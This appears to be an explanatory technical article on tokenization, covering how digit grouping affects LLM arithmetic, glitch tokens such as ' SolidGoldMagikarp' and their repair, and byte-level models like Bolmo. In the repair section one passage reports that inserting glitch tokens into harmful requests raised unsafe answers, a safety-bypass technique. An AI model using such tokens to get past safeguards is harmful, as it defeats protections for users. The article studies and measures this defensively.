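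Outsiders have to infer how closed models split numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, used Anthropic's token counter and found that Claude Opus 4.1 uses one token for every three digits, rounded up. This suggests that it splits numbers into groups of three, but the count would be the same whether the grouping started from the left or the right.

### The same sum under different cuts

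Take the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, an example from Singh and Strouse. Spaces mark the cuts:

| Rule | First addend | Second addend | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | 3 5 2 9 4 5 6 | 1 1 8 3 1 5 3 6 |
| Threes from the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| Threes from the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, the model can add 8,302,080 and 3,529,456 token by token: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Each sum is one token of the answer, 11,831,536. If a pair adds up to more than 999, a 1 carries over to the next pair.

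When digits are grouped from the left, the addends still line up, because both have seven digits. Adding the pairs gives 0 + 6 = 6, 208 + 945 = 1153 and 830 + 352 = 1182. Carrying the 1 from 1153 makes the columns 1183, 153 and 6. But the answer has eight digits, so the tokenizer cuts it into 118, 315 and 36. The 3 in 315 comes from the first pair and the 15 from the second. Only the first token of the answer depends on a single column and its carry, and it leaves out that column's last digit.

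A token contributes its value times 10 to the power of the number of digits after it. With groups from the right, every later token has three digits, so the model only needs to count the later tokens. With groups from the left, it also needs the length of the last token, which can be one, two or three digits. For example, the token 830 stands for 8,300,000 in 8302080, but for 83,000,000 if the number has one more digit at the end. When addends have different lengths, their tokens may also not line up.

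### Forcing the cuts with commas

Singh and Strouse wanted to test both directions on the same model, but OpenAI's interface accepts only text. So they wrote the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080. No token in the vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so each comma forces a split. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with up to eight solved examples in the prompt. With eight examples, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

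Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so the familiarity of commas in numbers probably doesn't explain the improvement alone. Singh and Strouse also tested whether extra tokens help by giving the model more computation before it answers. They put separators at the left-grouping cuts, which added just as many tokens, and accuracy did not recover. It often fell, perhaps because numbers rarely look like that in training text.

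The errors followed a regular pattern. In a larger set of sums, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either grouping when the answer had as many digits as one of the addends. When the answer was longer than both, as in the example above, accuracy with left grouping dropped to 8.25%. In almost all of these failures, the model got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first digit of the answer's second token, but in a sum like the one above, the addends' digits in that column are in their first tokens. The number of carries made little difference, so the sums with longer answers were probably not just harder. Singh and Strouse don't know what algorithm produces the error.

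The model could also fix the problem by adding the commas itself. When the prompt's examples showed it how to repeat the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the input already had commas. To add them, it must have recovered the digits from the left-grouped tokens, since it received nothing else.

Later versions of GPT-4 depended less on the direction, although the effect grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did at least as well with correctly placed commas as with plain numbers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers. Gemini appears to use single-digit tokens, so commas can't improve its grouping.

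Separators can lower accuracy even when they isolate every digit. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) put a vertical bar between all the digits of the addends, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.3%. The two conditions used different sums, so part of the gap may be chance, but the model evidently didn't benefit from the simpler tokens.

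### Longer numbers and newer models

Bie and colleagues asked seven models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums per length. All the models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. At those lengths, the digits divide evenly into three-digit tokens, so grouping from the left or the right gives the same cuts. This result is good evidence that the cuts still mattered in 2025 models, because the test didn't rely on unusual formatting. The pattern is hard to explain by answers having more digits than the numbers being added, since that happens in about 60% of such sums whatever the length.

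GPT-5's most common mistake was misalignment, which means adding the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The size of the shift depended on the tokenizer. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three digits, while Gemini 2.5 and the open model Gemma 3, which split numbers into single digits, typically shifted it by one.

However, the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, as long as a number doesn't mix tokens of different lengths. This seems plausible for very long numbers, because a 100-digit number has 100 positions to keep track of when split into single digits, but only 34 when split into groups of three. But the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

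Many other errors came from carries, and better alignment wouldn't remove them. Since a model writes the answer from the left, it has to decide whether to carry before it has written the digits that determine the carry. The models mostly failed in close cases, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors behaved largely as if they were independent. If each close case goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and 15 close cases, that is 74%.

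### Reading the sum or writing the answer

A language model reads and writes with the same vocabulary, so changing how numbers are split also changes what it must produce in one step. If 578 is a single token, the model must predict all three digits at once, whereas with three tokens it can predict them one at a time, and training corrects each prediction separately.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two effects in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition and chose the tokens of the addends and of the answer independently. The numbers were written backwards, so that carries moved in the same direction as the writing. These are the average accuracies of the five best trained models in each condition:

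| | Answer as digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Addends as digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Addends as one token each | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer's tokens cause the difference. Their training curves support this, because models with the same kind of answer tokens learned in much the same way. The accuracies in the table are less clear. Single-token addends lowered accuracy about as much as single-token answers, and accuracy dropped sharply only when the two were combined. Reading also mattered in Singh and Strouse's experiment, where having GPT-3.5 write only its answer with commas helped less than having it first repeat the whole sum with commas. So how numbers are split probably affects both reading and writing, in proportions that may differ between models.

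Large tokens don't hide the digits completely. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained linear probes on GPT-2's embeddings of whole numbers below 1,000, and the probes recovered the last digit (the remainder after division by 10) almost perfectly. In models that learned six-digit addition, the probes found such structure when the tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, but not when nearly every number was its own token. A vocabulary that covers six-digit numbers needs close to a million entries, most of which a model will rarely see, while groups of three need only about a thousand. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that Llama 3, which has tokens of up to three digits, solved every simple addition in the paper's test and processed the digit positions separately internally.

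Singh and Strouse proposed testing number tokenization more directly by training the same model on the same data and changing only where the tokenizer cuts numbers. Meister (2026) did something close to this in *TokEval*, with 1.27-billion-parameter models and 46 tokenizer configurations. One measure scores how well a tokenizer's cuts match groups of three digits counted from the right. For 8302080, the ideal cuts come after the first and fourth digits. Grouping from the left cuts after the third and sixth digits and scores 0. Splitting the number into single digits makes both ideal cuts but adds four others, so it scores 0.5.

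Models whose tokenizers scored higher tended to predict program code better. The score also correlated with two measures of general language ability, but Meister attributes those correlations to the algorithm that built the vocabulary. Predicting code is only loosely related to adding numbers, so these correlations are weak evidence about arithmetic.

### Giving the model the value directly

A tokenizer could avoid cutting numbers altogether by turning each one into a vector computed from its value. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) compare three such encodings in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*:

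- xVal multiplies one learned vector by the number. Its inputs have to fit into the range from −5 to 5, which leaves little precision if the numbers vary widely in size.
- FoNE represents a number by the positions of hands on a set of dials. On a dial with ten marks, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the mark for 2, the last digit of 12. Addition is therefore easy, but multiplication has no such shortcut, and the network first has to recover the digits.
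- BitTokens, their own proposal, uses the 64 bits with which computers commonly store decimal numbers. One bit holds the sign, 11 hold a power of two, and 52 hold the remaining factor. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². The encoding also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, which makes division easier to learn.

The test models were small and GPT-2-style, trained on web text and on 30 million examples of each number task. With BitTokens, they were nearly perfect at comparisons, addition, multiplication and division. With FoNE, they learned addition but had trouble with multiplication and division, and with xVal they did poorly on everything. Among ordinary tokenizers, splitting numbers into single digits consistently worked better than splitting them into groups of three. But ordinary tokens worked better than all three encodings for calculating averages, probably because the model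 writes the answer over several steps and can keep computing as it goes.

The advantage has not been shown in large models, and value encodings can lose details that digit tokens keep. The 64-bit format holds 15 to 17 significant digits, so 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become the same number. It also stores 2.5 and 2.50 identically. These losses may not matter in a calculation, but they do in an account number or a measurement whose final zero indicates its precision.

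*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) keeps the ordinary tokens and changes the training. It adds a penalty that pulls the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 towards a helix. Each number's coordinates are its size and its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, so numbers with the same last digit share a position on the ten-step circle. In a 53-million-parameter model trained on few arithmetic examples, this raised accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. Assigning the numbers to the wrong points on the helix made the model worse, so the benefit came from the arrangement and not just from adding a penalty. But the helix hurt multiplication, which suggests that no single arrangement suits every operation.

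### Reasoning and calculators

Step-by-step reasoning lets a model rewrite a number in a form it can use, much as GPT-3.5 did with the commas. It also lets the model store intermediate results, which helps with carries. In Dalton's tests, asking the finished Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to reason raised its accuracy on additions from 86.9% to 93.1%, counting only sums for which it completed an answer both with and without reasoning. At two earlier stages of its training, reasoning brought no significant gain, so the model also has to learn to use the steps well.

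Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models could add almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but needed 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single harder calculation, such as a multiplication or a standard deviation.

Calling a calculator or running a short program takes fewer resources and removes most of the errors. In Bie and colleagues' test, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code remained far more accurate than the others on long numbers. Its errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result. Kreitner and colleagues object that a model has to recognize every calculation, set it up correctly and wait for the answer. They also object that it can't use a tool for the numbers it handles internally while producing a single token.

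A model that uses a calculator has to copy the numbers out of its tokens. It can do this because grouping preserves every digit, whether the tokenizer groups from the left or the right. GPT-3.5 therefore had all the digits it needed for the sums it got wrong, and changing where the numbers were split was enough for it to get nearly all of them right.

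## Vocabulary entries that training barely used

GPT-3.5 could correct its own sums because groups of digits appeared so often in its training text that it had learned what each one stands for. Most vocabularies also have entries that hardly ever appear in the training text, so the model learns almost nothing about them. Researchers call these under-trained tokens or, when they cause odd behaviour, glitch tokens. Many are strings that anyone can read and copy, but a model may be unable to repeat, spell or explain them.

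### How an entry goes unused

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text, so it can contain tokens that rarely appear in training. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that GPT-4 misread " davidjl", with its leading space, as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string has its own token and may come from the name of a user with 163,477 posts on r/counting, a Reddit forum where users count upwards together, one number per post. A name on so many posts is frequent enough for byte-pair encoding to merge it into one token. But posts that contain only a number make poor training text, and if developers filter them out, the name stays in the vocabulary and largely vanishes from the training data. This explanation is inferred from the strings, but it fits many of them. Others seem to come from log files, online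 shops and video game add-ons.

A token can also go unused when the vocabulary is built from the model's own training text. In the toy corpus of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", later merges absorbed every "es" into "est" and every "lo" into "low", so two of the four new entries no longer appear in the tokenized corpus. Real vocabularies have such leftovers too. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", which the tokenizer of the open model Qwen3.8-27B needs to build "Infrastructure" but which hardly anyone writes on its own.

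### From an unused entry to a wrong answer

Each token's row in the embedding table starts out as random numbers. Each time a token occurs in the training text, training adjusts its row a little to improve the prediction of what follows. The row of a token that never occurs gets no such adjustment. It keeps its starting value, or it shrinks if the developers use weight decay, which multiplies the weights by a factor slightly below one at every step. With a learning rate η and a decay rate λ, a row that starts as e₀ becomes

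eₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ e₀

after n steps. If ηλ is 0.00003, for instance, the row shrinks to about 5% of its original length in 100,000 steps.

The model also has a row for each token at its output, which it uses to score that token as a candidate for the next one. Training adjusts this row even for unused tokens, because each step lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next. An unused token never comes next, so the model learns not to write it.

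To repeat a token, a model has to carry its identity from the input to the output. This can fail with an under-trained token because the later layers have never learned to interpret its input vector, and the output scores are biased against the right answer. Models also fail to spell or define such a token because they mostly infer a token's letters and meaning from the text in which it occurs, and this token has occurred in almost none.

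Some models, including GPT-2, use a single table for input and output vectors. In these models, training updates from the output also move the input vectors of unused tokens away from their starting values.

### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found such tokens in January 2023 while grouping similar embeddings from GPT-2 and GPT-J. The same few strings were repeatedly closest to the groups' centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". The number may come from r/counting, where TheNitromeFan was another frequent poster and the name would have appeared next to numbers. A version of GPT-3 replied to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk."

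They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and narrowed the failures to 374. They classed 133 as truly weird and 241 as merely confusing to the models. The second group includes many word fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". By mid-February, OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT, though other GPT-3 models still failed.

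In their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suggested that the vectors of these tokens had stayed close to their starting values. They also found that a token's position in the embedding space is an unreliable sign that it is one of the strange ones. The strange tokens lay near the centre of all the vectors in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but tended to be as far from it as possible in the largest GPT-2.

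A discussion under the same post includes a test of whether the token causes such errors. When a user put "rawdownload" in quotation marks, the tokenizer encoded it as a single token, and ChatGPT repeated it as "LL". Without the quotation marks, the string followed a space, so the tokenizer encoded it as " raw" and "download", and ChatGPT repeated it correctly. The quotation marks could themselves have affected the result, but Watkins replied that the tokenization explanation held across many variants of the prompt.

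### How this differs from lost and unread letters

The tokenizer loses no information when it encodes "rawdownload" as one token, but the model doesn't read the letters directly. Even so, a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" has usually learned a good deal about the letters in its tokens.

The vector of an unused token contains no information about how the token is spelled. Its random values may differ from those of every other token, so a classifier could learn to recognize that vector. However, a probe that has learned from other tokens which vectors go with which letters can't infer this token's letters from its vector. Asking the model to reason step by step is also unlikely to help, because it would first have to spell the token.

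Most affected tokens are less extreme cases that occur a few times in training. From those few examples, the model may learn roughly what kind of text a token belongs to but not how to reproduce it.

### Finding them in the weights

Rumbelow and Watkins had to prompt a model with its whole vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a search that first uses the model's weights to pick out suspicious tokens. For models with separate input and output tables, the main sign is a short input vector, because weight decay shrinks the vector of a token that never occurs in training. For models with a single table, they start from entries that are certain to be unused, such as those the developers reserved for later. They average the vectors of these entries and look for other tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction.

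They then prompt the model to repeat each suspicious token, and they count the token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1%. The threshold is strict, since a model that gives the right token a probability of 5% will still usually get it wrong. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J but only 10 in GPT-NeoX, though both open models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. GPT-J reused GPT-2's vocabulary, while the developers of GPT-NeoX built a new one from the model's training text. The models also differ in size, but a twentyfold difference is strong evidence that the main cause in GPT-J was the mismatch between the text used to build its vocabulary and the text used to train it.

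Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, found that glitch tokens cluster together in the embedding space. Searching these clusters took 73% fewer queries than testing every token, but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), a later method called GlitchMiner avoids assumptions about the embeddings and searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. The same paper warns against judging tokens by appearance. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it found groups of ethically concerning entries that had strongly affected the output weights, which suggests that they were too common in the training data, not too rare.

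### Do recent models still have them?

Models from 2025 and 2026 still have tokens that training barely used. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes an exploration in which the two models mistook " Nameeee" sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression.

OpenAI keeps GPT-5's weights private, but its open model GPT-oss uses essentially the same vocabulary. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) therefore used GPT-oss's embeddings to look for glitch tokens in GPT-5. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word meaning "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people", so it seems to have learned something about the token's meaning without learning to write it. About 936 of the roughly 200,000 tokens in GPT-oss have unusually short vectors, which Finke takes as a sign that they never occurred in training. A commenter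 objected that many factors affect a vector's length and that the argument depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay. Without a prompting test like Land and Bartolo's, the 936 tokens are only candidates.

Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. In one example, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts. They report that glitch tokens make up between 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral-7B) of a model's vocabulary.

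These figures don't mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because the definition is much broader. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Models often fail at spelling and counting even with tokens that were common in training, and the test ran Qwen3.8 with its reasoning switched off. For between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens, the model failed only at counting characters. The number of under-trained tokens is probably far smaller than the number of glitch tokens.

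Tang and colleagues also list Claude Opus 5 as a recent case. But the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* by Hruss (2026), describes how the model responds to the unfinished prompt "see the below", which is not a problem with a vocabulary entry.

### Building a better vocabulary

The GPT-NeoX result suggests that developers should build the vocabulary from the text they will train the model on. A vocabulary built this way may still include strings that are common in only one source. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three code models and found that 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 came from variable names or parts of them. The paper proposes tracking where each candidate token comes from, so that a few large code repositories can't fill the vocabulary with their own names.

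Another option is to fill the last places in the vocabulary with a different kind of token. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two Indian-language tokenizers with the same first 90% of entries. One filled the remaining 10% with more subword tokens, and the other with tokens that span several words. The second produced far fewer under-trained tokens in a small Llama model. However, the paper identified under-trained tokens only by how close their vectors were to those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training.

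Neither change fully removes the leftovers of merging. Deleting them is risky because longer tokens may depend on them. Tang and colleagues deleted the last merge that forms each glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. This repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal ones. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer could no longer form "Infrastructure" and split it into three pieces that the model handled badly. Because there are many more normal tokens than glitch tokens, both models ended up with more failing tokens than before.

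Several methods remove or bypass these entries. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) removes only tokens that no other merge needs. *Pruned BPE* (2026) keeps all the merges but leaves tokens that serve mainly as intermediate steps out of the model's vocabulary, which makes room for more useful entries. *LiteToken* (2026) works on existing models without further training. It lets the tokenizer finish its merges, then splits any intermediate tokens that remain. "Infrastructure" would stay whole, while "rastructure" on its own would reach the model as smaller, better-trained tokens.

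### Repairing a finished model

Splitting a token at its last merge doesn't always produce pieces that the model handles well. *GlitchPatch*, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, therefore ranks the other ways to build the same string from normal tokens, tests up to eight of them with prompts, and stores the best one if it also passes a separate check. A program then replaces every occurrence of the glitch token with the stored sequence before the input reaches the model.

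The table compares this with three earlier methods that work inside the model, using the average share of glitch tokens that each repaired across the ten models.

| Method | What it changes | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity inside the model as it runs | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings of the affected tokens | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | Tokens that the model receives | 85.1% |

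GlitchPatch has an advantage in this comparison because it selects each replacement using the same three kinds of task used to test the repair, though with differently worded prompts. Shorter tokens are also easier to spell, even when the original token was well trained. But when Tang and colleagues counted only the tokens that had failed the repetition task, the method still repaired 82.2% of them. It also raised average accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens from 45.2% to 67.8% on other tasks, such as answering questions about a name, copying text and completing identifiers in code.

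Replacing glitch tokens with single characters or bytes repaired only about half of them in the three models tested, even with no limit on how many tokens this added, and a coarser split worked better. A model also needs training on the pieces it receives, and ordinary words rarely appear in training as strings of single letters.

The repair may also make models safer. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the original models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them, compared with 6.1% for the repaired models. Another AI model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 93% of the time.

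About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative spelling in the vocabulary, because they are already single characters, bytes or other short units. Only a change to the model itself can help with these. The stored replacements apply to only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild them after further training. Rebuilding them takes up to about two hours on eight A100 processors.

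## Models that read bytes

Replacing a rarely trained token with single bytes often fails because the model has had little training on them, but a model that reads only bytes gets plenty. A byte has eight bits, so it has 256 possible values. UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, turns each character into one to four bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte ("cat" is 99, 97, 116), é takes two (195, 169), and most Chinese characters take three. A byte model therefore needs only 256 vocabulary entries plus a few special markers, while GPT-oss has about 200,000.

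People sometimes call such models tokenizer-free, but Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bolmo* that UTF-8 is itself a tokenizer, with bytes as its tokens. UTF-8 loses no information, because different texts always have different bytes, and in English text every letter is a separate byte.

The drawback is that a plain byte model needs more computation, because it has to process about four times as many positions as a subword model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the computation in large models happens in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. More efficient attention therefore doesn't solve the problem, because these layers still have to run on every byte.

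### Running the large network on groups of bytes

The Byte Latent Transformer, developed at Meta, saves computation by running its large network less often. A small network, the local encoder, reads the bytes and combines them into groups with one vector each. A large transformer then processes the groups. A second small network, the local decoder, uses the results to predict the text one byte at a time. If the small networks need c operations per byte, the large one needs C operations per group, and a group has g bytes on average, the cost per byte is roughly

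c + C/g.

Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, so the large network runs 45% less often with groups of 8 bytes. Unlike tokens, the groups don't come from a fixed list, so any string of bytes can form one.

The simplest way to choose the boundaries is to cut after every k bytes, but the same word then gets different cuts depending on where it starts. Cutting at spaces keeps words whole, but this doesn't work for languages that don't put spaces between words. Pagnoni and colleagues instead start a new group where the text becomes hard to predict. They train a separate byte model with 100 million parameters and calculate its uncertainty about each next byte, known as entropy:

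H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the next byte is v. After "strawb", the small model may give "e" a probability of 99% and one other byte 1%, which makes H about 0.08 bits. After the space that follows "strawberry", eight letters might be equally likely, which makes H 3 bits. With a threshold of 1.5 bits, for example, the next word starts a new group and the "e" doesn't. A second version of the rule looks for a sharp rise in entropy from one byte to the next.

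Pagnoni and colleagues compared 8-billion-parameter models trained with the same amount of computation. A model with Llama 3's design and tokenizer averaged 60.0 on seven tests. The byte models averaged 59.7 with the entropy threshold, 61.1 with the rule about rises in entropy and 58.0 with cuts at spaces. The space-based model also used longer groups and saw more text, so the boundaries alone may not explain its lower score.

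H-Net, another design from 2025, learns its boundaries together with the rest of the model. It compares each byte's vector with the previous byte's and places a boundary where the two differ enough, so it doesn't need a separate entropy model.

When bytes are grouped, the large network receives one vector for several letters, much as it does with subword tokens. But the small encoder computes this vector from the letters, so it can learn a general way to represent spelling instead of learning each token's spelling separately. The decoder also has direct access to information about the individual bytes. A grouped model can still fail to use a letter, but it doesn't have to infer the letter from how a token occurs in other texts.

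### Converting a finished model

Training a competitive byte model from scratch is expensive, so Minixhofer and colleagues made one, Bolmo, by converting an existing tokenized model. They started from Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They kept its large transformer and replaced its tokenizer and output layer with a small encoder and decoder and a component that predicts boundaries. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as "Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes", according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

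Bolmo's boundaries are meant to match those of the old tokenizer, so that the large network receives the kind of pieces it already knows. This is difficult for a component that reads strictly from left to right. A subword tokenizer may cut "flowerbed" after "flower" but keep "flowers" whole, and the two words are identical up to the r. Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt. It gives each position t a boundary score

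p = ½(1 − cos(qₜ₊₁, kₜ)),

where k comes from the current byte's vector, q comes from the next byte's, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. The score runs from 0 for identical directions to 1 for opposite ones, and Bolmo cuts where it exceeds a threshold. When Bolmo writes, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the decoder predicts each byte together with whether a boundary follows it.

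The conversion has two stages. In the first, which uses text amounting to 9.8 billion subword tokens, the large transformer stays fixed while the new parts learn to imitate Olmo 3:

- The boundary predictor learns where the old tokenizer would cut, and soon gets more than 99% of positions right.
- The encoder learns to produce vectors that have the same effect on the transformer's first four layers as the old embeddings.
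- The decoder learns to match Olmo's probabilities. If Olmo gives " the" a probability of 5%, the probabilities that Bolmo gives to the space, t, h, e and the boundary should also multiply to 5%.

In the second stage, the whole model trains on another 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, or about 173 billion bytes, and can learn to use the letters in ways that Olmo couldn't. Minixhofer and colleagues say this is less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

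Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) reports that Bolmo is slightly slower than the subword model it was made from, writing about 125 bytes per second compared with 150. Bolmo could also reuse later training of Olmo 3. Adding the weight changes from Olmo's instruction training to Bolmo's transformer raised Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the trained Olmo's 66.9%.

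### How much of the improvement comes from bytes

Bolmo comes closest to a controlled swap of tokenizers in a capable model. To separate the effect of bytes from that of extra training, Minixhofer and colleagues also trained the ordinary Olmo 3 on the same data for another 39.3 billion tokens. The table gives average scores for each group of tests. The character tests cover spelling and edits such as inserting, deleting and swapping letters.

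| Tests | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, trained further | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Other questions and text completion | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Bolmo gained 19.1 points on character tasks, but the subword model gained 15.0 from the extra training alone. The training data included 75 million tokens of spelling exercises, about 0.04% of the total, built from words that don't appear in the English character test. So most of the improvement came from the extra training, and reading bytes added about four points. Minixhofer and colleagues also observed that byte models didn't learn these skills when their short training left out such exercises.

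Three older models trained on bytes from the start, including a Byte Latent Transformer of comparable size, scored between 47 and 50 on the character tests, below the original Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 made up for its tokenizer by training on much more text. Direct access to letters seems to make spelling easier to learn, but a model still has to learn how to use them.

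On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Bolmo solved 40.6% at the first attempt and Olmo 3 solved 49.0%. With 16 attempts per problem, Bolmo led 74.7% to 71.1%. Its attempts seem to vary more, which may depend on how the models sample their answers. In mathematics, extra training accounts for 5.5 of the 6.4 points that Bolmo lost.

The comparison still changes more than the tokenizer. Bolmo has about 330 million more parameters than Olmo 3, and its new parts had an additional training stage. It also keeps Olmo's table of token embeddings and adds to each byte's vector the embedding of the longest subword token that ends at that byte. Because it has these embeddings and nearly the same boundaries, Bolmo is closer to a subword model that can also see the letters than to a model without subwords. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of access to letters fairly well, but is weaker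 evidence of what a model would learn if it had never used subword tokens.

### One byte at a time

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) went further in *One Byte, One Token* and converted Qwen3.8-27B without grouping the bytes. Its tokenizer already had an entry for each of the 256 bytes, so they deleted the merged tokens and kept the rest of the network as it was. This reduced the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, including special markers and unused slots. They then trained the model on 4.77 gigabytes of Chinese and English text, about half from Wikipedia and most of the rest written by the original model.

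The converted model showed no clear loss on tests of advanced mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It lost about five points on a Chinese exam. Without reasoning, its average on an English character test rose from 75.2% to 84.0%. A set of Chinese tasks gave more varied results:

| Task | Original | Bytes | Original, reasoning | Bytes, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap characters | 13.0% | 50.5% | 84% | 98% |
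| Reverse a string | 6.0% | 25.5% | 59% | 93% |
| Count a character | 12.0% | 36.5% | 93% | 100% |
| Give the pronunciation | 98.0% | 91.5% | 99% | 88% |
| Find a homophone | 96.5% | 57.5% | 99% | 88% |
| Count the strokes | 63.0% | 47.0% | 69% | 34% |

The byte model did better on the first three tasks, which all require working with the characters in the prompt. But without reasoning, it reversed only a quarter of the strings and got about a third of the counts right, so separate units don't guarantee that a model keeps track of position or number. Zhang and colleagues didn't train the subword model further on the same data, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the bytes. That data included a dictionary of 12,126 Chinese characters, and Bolmo's results show how much such practice can help.

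The other three tasks require knowledge about a character that its bytes don't contain. In the original model, most common characters had their own tokens, and the model had learned facts about each one. The byte model has to recognize a sequence of three bytes and link it to the same facts again. Its training dictionary included pronunciations, but this wasn't enough to restore all of that knowledge. The homophone score may overstate the loss, because the model chose the first option in 71 of its 85 wrong answers.

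The conversion also caused problems in other languages. The byte model copied a sentence exactly in all 22 languages tested, so the text evidently reached it intact. But without reasoning, it could still translate and answer questions properly in only 11 of them, compared with 21 for the original model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which included only Chinese and English. The test was rough, with three short tasks per language.

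Without groups, the model wrote 7.7 Chinese characters per second, compared with 33.1 for the original on the same processor. It took about 30 seconds to start answering a prompt of 65,536 bytes, while the original took 4.5. Writing in bytes also creates new errors. For example, é is 195, 169 and è is 195, 168, so one wrong byte can change the accent. In other cases, the bytes don't form a valid character, and the software has to block such combinations. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model got stuck in loops more easily. The usual remedy is to lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but it had no effect here because nearly every common byte appears within a few steps.

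### Giving single letters to a subword model

The converse experiment leaves the model unchanged and splits its input into single characters, so "cat" reaches the model as c, a and t. This works because a subword vocabulary normally includes single-character tokens, although the tokenizer rarely spells out whole words with them. The text stays the same, so a log of the text alone wouldn't show the change.

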